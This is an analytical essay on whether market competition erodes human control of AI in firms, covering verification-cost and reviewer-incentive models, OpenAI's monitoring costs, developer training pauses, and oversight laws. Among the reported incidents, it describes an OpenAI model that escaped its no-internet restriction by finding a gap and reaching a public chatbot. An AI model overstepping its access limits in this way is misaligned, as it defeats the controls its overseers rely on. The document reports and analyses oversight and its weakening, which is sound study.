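Catalini, Hui and Wu (2026), in *Some Simple Economics of AGI*, deal more directly with human control by comparing the cost of having AI do a task with the cost of having a person verify the result. The cost of using AI keeps falling as computing gets cheaper and AI systems learn more, but the cost of verification falls much more slowly because checking takes human time and experience. They use the term "measurability gap" for the growing difference between what AI can do and what people can afford to check.

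On this account, chat, images and short pieces of computer code were among the first widely used products of AI because people could check them in seconds. Longer and more important tasks are harder to check. Catalini and colleagues sort tasks into four groups:

| | People can afford to check the result | People cannot afford to check the result |
|---|---|---|
| **Cheap to automate** | Safe industrial zone | Runaway risk zone |
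| **Hard to automate** | Human artisan zone | Pure tacit zone |

As automation gets cheaper, more tasks move into the runaway risk zone, where it is "privately rational" to use AI without checking it. For example, suppose a lawyer charges a firm $100 to draft a contract or $50 to check one drafted by AI, and catches every mistake. Unchecked mistakes cost the firm an average of $20 per contract and its customers $80, so the firm saves an average of $30 per contract by not checking.

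When the AI's price is $90 a contract, the firm uses the lawyer, because an unchecked AI contract would cost it $110 and a checked one $140. When the AI's price falls to $1, an unchecked contract costs the firm $21 and a checked one $51. So the firm switches directly from the lawyer to AI without human control. If we include the customers' losses, the unchecked contract costs $101, so checking would have been much better.

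This too is an argument about incentives, and it would apply even to a firm without rivals. It has the same structure as the example of the sawmill's night watchman, in which the neighbours bore most of the damage from a fire. If the law made the firm pay for its customers' losses, the firm would have the contracts checked. Catalini and colleagues recommend liability rules partly for this reason. They also warn that, without such rules, reckless firms could outcompete safe ones, which is an argument about selection.

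They also expect human control to weaken from within. If AI does the routine work that beginners used to learn from, fewer people will become expert enough to check it. Experts who record what they know as training data help build their own replacements. Using one AI system to check another may create false confidence, because both may miss the same mistakes. Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas add, citing a 2025 paper by Bastani and Cachon, that as AI becomes more reliable, it becomes prohibitively expensive to give people a good enough reason to oversee it carefully.

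But Catalini and colleagues also tell companies that their most defensible advantage will increasingly be the ability to verify results. If customers will pay enough extra for results that somebody has checked and will stand behind, human control has no net cost, and a profit maximizer would keep it. Their framework therefore does not imply that competition always works against human control. The outcome depends on whether customers can recognize good checking and whether firms have to pay for the harm they cause.

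### Firms that could be copied

Winter pointed out that selection can favour a way of working only if it persists. The essayist Gwern Branwen, in *Evolution as Backstop for Reinforcement Learning*, argues that human firms barely evolve because they do not meet this condition. Firms differ greatly in efficiency, and some go bankrupt, but the best ones do not fill the economy with copies of themselves. A new division may be nothing like its parent company, and a company may stop resembling its earlier self as it grows and its staff change. Branwen attributes this to firms being made up of people, who are hard to copy.

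Bankruptcy also reveals very little about which of a firm's decisions were good. Branwen notes that it is a single yes-or-no outcome of what may have been billions of decisions. Finding the good ones would require comparing many firms that reliably repeated the same decisions.

In *What fully automated firms will look like*, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel (2025) argues that AI would change this. A company staffed and managed entirely by AI systems could copy its best engineer, or a whole successful team, with all their skills and knowledge. It could also use copies of one chief executive as its middle managers. Patel considers the resulting ability to evolve the most profound difference between AI firms and human ones, though he was only 25 per cent sure that his essay roughly described how such firms would work.

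Exact copying matters because errors can cancel the advantage of a better way of working. Suppose operations that use the better way grow by 10 per cent a year, while others grow by 8 per cent. If 5 per cent of the better operations slip back into ordinary habits each year, their group grows by only 4.5 per cent (1.10 × 0.95 = 1.045) and falls behind the others, even though its members are more profitable. If copying is exact, the group grows by the full 10 per cent and gains on the others every year.

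The effect of copying on selection depends on who can make the copies. Patel expects intellectual property to protect successful firms. General Motors could hire Tesla's engineers, for example, but could not get Tesla's self-driving software without stealing it. A successful firm could then expand without helping its rivals catch up, which would strengthen selection. If anyone could instantly copy the most productive firm without limit, Dutta and Radner's exception would apply, and competition for investors would leave firms no money to spend on a costly principle.

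Exact copying would preserve a firm's good and bad principles equally well, but human control is probably the hardest part of an automated firm to copy. If ten people oversee a firm's AI systems and the firm grows tenfold by copying those systems, it needs 90 more people to keep the same level of oversight. Unless the firm finds and trains them, human control weakens as it grows, without anyone deciding to give it up.

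Patel thinks profits and losses would still discipline automated firms from outside. But he expects a worse conflict between managers and shareholders, because the AI managers would know almost everything about the firm and the shareholders almost nothing. Shareholders might see profits rising without being able to tell how the firm was making them.

### Natural selection or breeding?

In *The Selfish Machine?*, Boudry and Friederich object that Hendrycks uses "natural selection" in two senses. The broad sense covers any process that meets Lewontin's three conditions, which AI development may meet and dog breeding does. The narrow sense covers only blind selection, where nobody chooses which individuals reproduce, and this is the kind that tends to produce selfishness. Breeders have made many dogs meek and obedient by choosing which ones had puppies. People likewise decide which AI systems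 to develop, copy and sell, and they can reject systems that deceive or disobey them.

Boudry and Friederich add that AI companies borrow ideas from one another, often across otherwise separate lines of development. Designers also make large planned changes rather than waiting for small random ones. Both practices make AI development less like evolution in nature.

This is a strong objection to the step from selection to selfishness, but it does not show that AI is safe. Boudry and Friederich point out that an army might breed AI systems to be deadly, just as some people have bred dogs to fight. A firm that selects AI systems for profit will get systems that raise profit, including some that do so by harming people who have no influence over the firm.

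Boudry and Friederich reply that competition has made other dangerous technologies safer. Airlines compete partly on their safety records. After the bombing of a Pan Am flight over Lockerbie in 1988 exposed serious security failures, legal settlements contributed to the airline's bankruptcy. Nuclear power also became much safer, although critics had expected competition to erode its standards. In these industries, customers, regulators and courts made unsafe practices expensive for firms. They accept that this may be harder with AI, because it has many more uses and engineers understand its workings less well.

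Their argument depends on people continuing to decide which AI systems spread. They agree with Hendrycks that AI systems that copied themselves and competed without human supervision could be a grave danger. Kulveit and colleagues fear that competition will lead people to hand over those decisions. The comparison with breeding is no answer to that fear, because it assumes that the breeders stay in charge.

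### Would people let it happen?

*Why do we need social singularity?* (Jedlička, 2026) criticizes *Gradual Disempowerment* and a similar scenario for including only feedback that makes the danger worse. He writes that in both, society slides towards catastrophe without meaningful opposition. He expects people to react to AI before it takes over their roles, and thinks the resulting conflicts could slow, redirect or reverse its spread.

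Kulveit and colleagues do discuss resistance through strikes, boycotts and regulation, but argue that each would weaken as AI spread. Strikers would lose their leverage if AI could do their work, and companies that profited from automation could spend the money influencing politicians and public opinion. The disagreement is therefore largely about timing. Resistance is more likely to succeed if it begins while firms and governments still need human workers. Jedlička's argument makes early resistance more plausible, but does not show that it would succeed.

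Kulveit and colleagues propose, among other measures, requiring human oversight of important decisions. Like a law that makes every workshop use better wood, this would impose the cost on a firm's rivals too. Mowshowitz doubts that it would work, because he expects countries to undercut one another's rules and overseers to approve whatever the AI recommends when they don't understand a decision.

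Expecting to lose control to AI could also help to cause it. Jedlička gives the standard example of a sound bank that fails because its customers expect it to fail and withdraw their money. If managers believed that no firm with human control could survive, they might give up that control before any competitor forced them to, and investors might refuse to fund firms that kept it. Penrose had a similar concern about descriptions that made business growth seem natural and inevitable.

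### How well do institutions serve people now?

The first of the six claims in *Gradual Disempowerment* is that today's institutions are "fairly aligned" with what people want. Mowshowitz, who accepts the paper's conclusion, thinks this is generous. In his view, institutions often serve people terribly and can keep doing so because modern economies produce enough to absorb the waste. Kulveit and colleagues claim only that some mechanisms now keep institutions partly in line with what people want, and that AI threatens to weaken those mechanisms. They add in a footnote that they do not mean institutions are just or satisfy people completely.

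That weaker claim is enough to argue that things could get worse, but it makes the size of the loss harder to judge. If companies and governments already ignore most people much of the time, those people have less influence to lose. Institutions that serve people badly may also be slow to notice the danger or act on it, which would make the loss more likely.

The selection argument about firms does not depend on this claim, because a firm that oversees its AI may lose market share whether or not the economy serves people well. But the claim affects how much the public benefits from human control. A person who can stop a firm's AI system protects the public only if they are willing to stop it when it makes money by doing harm.

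## Do the argument's conditions hold for firms that keep humans in control of AI?

The selection argument applies fully to human control only if control has a net cost, rivals avoid that cost by dropping control, and nobody compensates the firms that keep it. The evidence from 2025 and 2026 is thin, because much of it comes from models and small experiments, and the company cases involve a few rich AI developers.

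### Does human control have a net cost?

The net cost of human control is what a firm spends on it, minus the losses it prevents and the revenue it brings in. If an AI system often makes expensive mistakes, checking its work pays for itself and a profit maximizer would do it. Checking may stop paying for itself as the AI improves.

Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky (2025), in *Designing Human-AI Collaboration*, found that people put in less effort when the AI made a confident prediction. The best policy was to let the AI decide the cases it was confident about and give people the rest. Also showing people the AI's predictions added almost nothing to the gain from dividing the cases. A profit maximizer would therefore keep paying for human judgment in uncertain cases, but an owner who wanted people to approve every decision would gain little from it. These results cover the quality of ordinary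 decisions but not the value of being able to stop a system that goes badly wrong.

Even when checking an AI's work is worthwhile, a firm may find it hard to get reviewers to do it carefully, as Hamsa Bastani and Gérard Cachon of the Wharton School explained in 2025. An employer usually can't see how carefully a reviewer reads, so it pays for results. But if the AI is nearly always right, a reviewer who approves everything unread gets almost the same results as one who reads every word.

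Suppose a workshop's AI system orders materials, and each mistaken order costs the workshop $10,000. An employee who reads an order carefully will catch any mistake, but wants at least $1 for the effort. The owner pays the employee a bonus for each order that turns out to be right. If the AI gets one order in ten wrong, careful reading raises the employee's chance of a bonus by ten percentage points, so a $10 bonus is just enough to make the effort worthwhile. The table shows what happens as the AI improves.

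| Orders the AI gets wrong | Average loss prevented by reading an order | Bonus needed for each correct order |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10 | $1,000 | $10 |
| 1 in 100 | $100 | $100 |
| 1 in 1,000 | $10 | $1,000 |

In the last row, reading an order still prevents a loss ten times as large as the effort it takes. But the owner would have to pay a hundred times what reading saves, because the employee collects the bonus on nearly every order. The owner could get the money back by charging the employee for the job, but pay cannot be negative in these models.

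Yin, Su and Li (2026) proved in *Overcoming the Incentive Collapse Paradox* that the problem is general. If the reviewer's pay rises in proportion to the number of correct results, expected pay must be at least C/p, where p is the AI's error rate and C depends on how much effort the employer wants. More elaborate schemes may slow the rise in required pay as p approaches zero, but if they reward only accuracy, it still grows without limit.

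Yin and colleagues also found that the owner can solve this problem by putting deliberate mistakes into a few orders and paying a bonus only for catching those. If one order in 20 is a test and the bonus is $20, careful reading earns the employee an average of $1 an order, however rarely the AI makes mistakes of its own. In the last row of the table, this would cut the cost of careful reading from $1,000 an order to about $1, plus the cost of preparing the tests.

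The tests must look like the AI's real mistakes, or employees will read only the orders that seem suspicious. Yin and colleagues mainly had data labelling in mind, and realistic mistakes may be much harder to invent for a factory design or a merger. Even at $1 an order, review stops paying for itself once the AI makes few enough mistakes. If the AI got one order in 100,000 wrong, reading an order would prevent an average loss of only ten cents.

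A similar problem can arise in finance. In the model in *Artificial Intelligence and the Rents of Finance Workers* (Colliard and Zhao, 2025), better AI makes an investment more likely to succeed even if the worker slacks off, so the firm must pay more to make effort worthwhile. But most of this is theory, and *When Thinking Pays Off* (2025) describes the role of incentives in people's work with AI as largely unexplored.

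According to Knowledge at Wharton's *When Better AI Makes Oversight Harder*, a firm in this position may delay using advanced AI, choose a less reliable system that keeps people alert, or rely on the AI and accept occasional failures. Only the last option gives up human control, but the first two could leave the firm with higher costs than its rivals.

### Keeping reviewers skilled

Reviewers also need enough skill to recognize a mistake, and they may lose it if the AI does all the work. *The Institutional Window* (2026) models this cost. People learn by dealing with cases that the AI gets wrong, and forget when they leave cases to the AI. To keep their skill constant, they have to work on a share of cases equal to

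γ/(φπ + γ)

where π is the AI's failure rate, φ is how fast people learn from failures and γ is how fast they forget.

If people learn ten times as fast as they forget, they must work on 50 per cent of cases when the AI fails one time in ten, 91 per cent when it fails one time in 100, and 99 per cent when it fails one time in 1,000. For radiology, the paper concludes that doctors would have to read more than nine scans in ten without decisive help from the AI, which would eliminate most of the saving from using it.

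These figures depend on the assumption that people learn nothing from checking correct work. If checking a correct result teaches half as much as dealing with a failure, the share of cases needed is 15 per cent when the AI fails one time in ten and 17 per cent when it fails one time in 1,000. As the paper points out, the share still rises as the AI improves, but the rise is so small that the cost is modest. How much people learn from checking correct work therefore matters more than the AI's exact failure rate.

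### A figure from one developer

OpenAI, the developer of ChatGPT, has published one of the few cost figures from a real company. In August 2026, it introduced monitoring that alerts staff who can halt a model's activity. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) puts the computing used for monitoring at roughly 20 per cent of the computing being monitored.

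The effect on a company's total costs depends on how much computing it monitors. If the monitored computing made up a tenth of all spending, monitoring would add 2 per cent to total costs. OpenAI did not say how much it expected to save by preventing accidents, so the net cost could be much smaller, or negative.

### When control prevents ruin

Human control may be most valuable for preventing rare failures that would close the firm. A few years of accounts can easily fail to show this benefit, because firms without human control may also avoid such failures for years, just as most sawmills without a night watchman go ten years without a serious fire.

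Suppose human control lowers a firm's yearly growth factor from 1.10 to 1.08. Without it, the firm has a chance h each year of an AI failure that ruins it, and control removes this risk completely. If there are many firms and their failures are independent, those without control grow as a group by a factor of 1.10 × (1 − h) a year. Firms with control gain market share if

1.08 > 1.10 × (1 − h)

so h must be more than about 1.8 per cent.

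| Yearly chance of ruin without control | Yearly growth factor of the group without control | Long-run effect |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 1.100 | The group without control doubles in relative size every 38 years |
| 1% | 1.089 | The group without control doubles in relative size every 84 years |
| 3% | 1.067 | The group with control doubles in relative size every 57 years |
| 5% | 1.045 | The group with control doubles in relative size every 21 years |

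Nobody has a good estimate of h for real firms, because few have used capable AI for long and the systems keep changing. Looking only at surviving firms could also mislead. If h is 3 per cent, about 54 in 100 firms without control are still open after 20 years, and each is 44 per cent larger than a firm with control. An observer who compared only these survivors would conclude that control had put firms at a disadvantage, even though the group without it had shrunk relative to the group with it.

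The threshold also rises if control is imperfect. If control removes only half of the risk, firms with control gain share only when h is above about 3.6 per cent.

Failures may not be independent, since many firms could be using the same AI model. If all the firms without human control would fail together, they gain ground every year until the failure, and then all close at once. The failure will happen eventually, however small h is. But if h is 1 per cent, it takes a century on average, and people could start new firms without human control immediately afterwards.

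The calculation leaves out harm to outsiders, so the threshold is still 1.8 per cent even if the failure that closes a firm also does its neighbours damage worth a hundred times the firm's value. Making the firm liable for that damage would not change the threshold, because a ruined firm has no money left to pay.

Liability can matter for failures that a firm would otherwise survive. Suppose a firm without human control has a 1 per cent chance each year of a failure that ruins it and a 2 per cent chance of one that harms only outsiders. If the firm does not have to pay for the harm to outsiders, h is 1 per cent and firms without control gain share. If courts award damages large enough to close the firm, h rises to 3 per cent and firms with control gain share instead.

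### Do rivals drop it?

Companies can replace workers quickly. Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas report that the American payments company Block cut nearly half of its 10,000 staff in February 2026, saying that AI had made many of their jobs unnecessary, and that its chief executive, Jack Dorsey, expected most companies to reach the same conclusion within a year. But we can't tell from the number of layoffs whether the remaining staff can still stop the company's AI systems.

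Managers may also become less careful. Emma Wiles of Boston University and researchers from Boston Consulting Group surveyed human resources and finance managers and ran a randomized experiment. According to HCAMag's *The hidden cost of calling your AI agent an employee*, managers who thought of an AI system as a coworker reviewed its work less carefully than those who thought of it as software. This could happen in a firm with no rivals, so competition isn't necessarily the cause when human control declines.

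The best-documented cases involve AI developers, which have to control the models they are building. On 20 September 2026, an OpenAI model that was supposed to have no internet access found a gap in the company's restrictions and reached a public chatbot. IANS's *OpenAI pauses training, evaluation of top AI models* (2026) quotes the company's decision to stop that training run, then pause all other training and evaluation of its most capable models and any use of them with tools. Radar Digital's *OpenAI resumes AI training with internet blocked* (2026) reports that training resumed on 1 October, after 11 days.

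OpenAI said the pause had a competitive cost, according to *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026). The case shows that a leading developer can pause for 11 days, or 3 per cent of a year, and stay in business. It doesn't show that OpenAI gave up profit overall, since another incident might have cost it more than the delay. A profit maximizer worried about ruin could have made the same decision.

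When OpenAI announced an earlier two-week pause in some training in August, Anthropic, its main rival and the developer of the Claude models, at first replied that its own safeguards prevented the kind of behaviour that might require a pause. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) noted that both companies were slowing or limiting some work, but neither was stopping.

In November, however, Anthropic delayed the first stage of training its next model by at least six weeks, mainly to improve its security and alignment. Landymore (2026), in *Sam Altman Says He’s Deeply Concerned AI Is Progressing Too Fast*, reports that the company was not responding to a particular incident, which makes the delay a somewhat better example of a voluntary sacrifice than OpenAI's pause. The delay also counts against the idea that rivals always use a competitor's caution to get ahead, although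 two companies over four months are very little evidence.

The April 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, which sets out the safeguards its models need, already allowed the company to relax some requirements if another developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI would have to announce the change, judge that it did not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, and keep its own safeguards stronger than the other developer's.

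A clause like this lets weaker safeguards spread as companies adjust, without any company losing customers or closing. But if every developer had the same clause and kept to it, none could use it to be the first to weaken its safeguards. The danger would come from a developer that had no such policy or broke its own.

Developers have also discussed slowing down together. In September 2026, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, raised the possibility of coordinating a voluntary pause with rivals. Siddiqui (2026), in *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible*, thought agreement might be difficult. In October, The Information's *OpenAI’s ‘Pacing 2.0’ Problem* also said it might be difficult to get all the leading developers to agree on a pace.

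On 30 November, in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, called for limits on how far AI may exceed human abilities. One of their reasons was that a developer that holds back alone can fall behind its competitors. This is the selection argument, made by people with direct experience of the competition. They also have an interest in making it, because it gives them a reason to keep going until their rivals agree to stop.

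### Will customers and investors pay?

Customers have a reason to pay for AI that serves them well. In *The Coasean Singularity?*, Shahidi, Rusak and colleagues (2025) expect people to want an AI agent, like a human one, to be capable, know what they want and act faithfully for them. But they are less sure how much people will pay for this. Customers will also want to know when an agent is likely to fail, which is hard for a seller to explain.

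An AI system can serve its customer faithfully and still harm other people. A customer who pays for an AI system that won't overspend on a holiday may pay nothing extra for one that won't damage a stranger's business. Customers are therefore more likely to fund human control that protects them than control that protects outsiders.

OpenAI chose not to bill customers for its new monitoring, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI puts a 20% compute cost on its new AI safety monitoring*. The company must therefore cover the cost from existing revenue or investors. Its decision suggests it did not expect customers to accept a separate charge, though it may have hoped to win their trust and earn the money back later.

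Some customers want fewer restrictions. Anthropic sought assurances that the US military would not use Claude for autonomous weapons or mass surveillance of Americans. The government refused any restrictions, and the Pentagon designated the company a supply-chain risk. A federal appeals court upheld the designation by two votes to one in September 2026, and Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case (The Next Web, *Anthropic asks the full appeals court to rehear its Pentagon case*, 2026). A California court had found a parallel designation under another law to be unconstitutional retaliation for the company's speech, according to the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer (*Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld*, 2026).

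The dispute resembles white customers' avoidance of businesses that served everyone, since a powerful buyer made a principle more expensive to keep. But it concerns what a customer may do with AI, and only the restriction on autonomous weapons has much to do with human control. We also can't tell from the dispute what the restrictions cost on net, since they may have attracted other customers or employees. Anthropic kept its position and stayed in business, but a supplier with only one large customer might not have been able to do both.

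Microsoft has announced a commitment to human control of AI that could prove expensive. Its AI division aims to build systems that are "subordinate, controllable, and designed to serve human interests" (Digital Watch, *Suleyman sets limits for safer superintelligence at Microsoft*). A draft code of conduct for its models, published in September 2026, ranks human control above capability, autonomy and finishing a task. Models would have to accept being shut down, and to fail at a task rather than work around the rules. Microsoft had not yet used the draft in training and planned for a revised version to guide development from 2027, according to THE Journal's *Microsoft Drafts AI Code of Conduct, Emphasizes Human Control* (2026).

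In the draft, Microsoft says what it is willing to give up, but no lost sale has yet tested that willingness. Microsoft also earns large profits from other products, so it could fund an unprofitable principle for years. OpenAI and Anthropic can raise very large sums from investors. All three are more like the workshop selling tables for $50 than the one selling them for $42, so their survival would be weak evidence of whether a small firm with many close rivals could afford human control.

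### Do laws impose the cost on everyone?

If the law requires every firm to keep human control, rivals cannot gain by dropping it. The European Union's AI Act, passed in 2024, requires human oversight of high-risk AI systems, including many used in hiring and lending. This requirement was due to apply to most such systems from August 2026, but in November 2025 the European Commission proposed delaying it until as late as December 2027, and until August 2028 for AI built into certain regulated products.

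An older EU law, the General Data Protection Regulation, already restricts fully automated decisions that significantly affect people. The World Economic Forum's *The oversight paradox* explains that a token human review does not satisfy this law, because the reviewer must have the authority and knowledge to overrule the machine. Neither law is likely to cover a workshop's system for ordering wood, so an owner who has somebody approve those orders gets no legal protection against competition from a rival who doesn't.

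American state laws mostly require large AI developers to disclose what they do. California's law, in force since January 2026, requires them to publish safety frameworks, protect whistleblowers and report serious incidents within 15 days. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* covers the company's duties under this law and the EU's AI Act. New York's law takes effect on 1 January 2027 and applies to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue. They will have 72 hours to report a critical safety incident, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026). An Illinois law will also require annual independent audits from 2028, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026).

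These laws could help customers and investors find out which developers keep their promises, but that is different from requiring every firm to employ people who can stop its AI. New York's maximum fine for a first violation is $1 million, which is at most 0.2 per cent of the annual revenue of any company the law covers. A developer that cared only about profit might find the fine cheaper than a long delay, although it could also lose customers if the violation became public.

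In *The AI policy window is open. We need to act*, OpenAI (Lehane, 2026) calls for mandatory national safety requirements and promises to support state laws until Congress acts. In Davies's model of child labour, the ethical firm prefers its rival to keep behaving badly, because customers pay for the difference. A developer that wants its rivals to bear the same costs may therefore doubt that customers will pay enough for safety. But it may also expect smaller rivals to struggle more to afford compliance.

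Even a law that applies to every firm may equalize only part of the cost of human control. The World Economic Forum article argues that regulation can guarantee a person the chance to intervene, but not the ability to tell when intervention is needed. Its example is pilots, who must regularly fly without autopilot to keep their skills. If a law requires only that somebody approve each decision, a firm that pays for practice and careful reading will have higher costs than a rival that pays people to click "approve", even though both obey the law.
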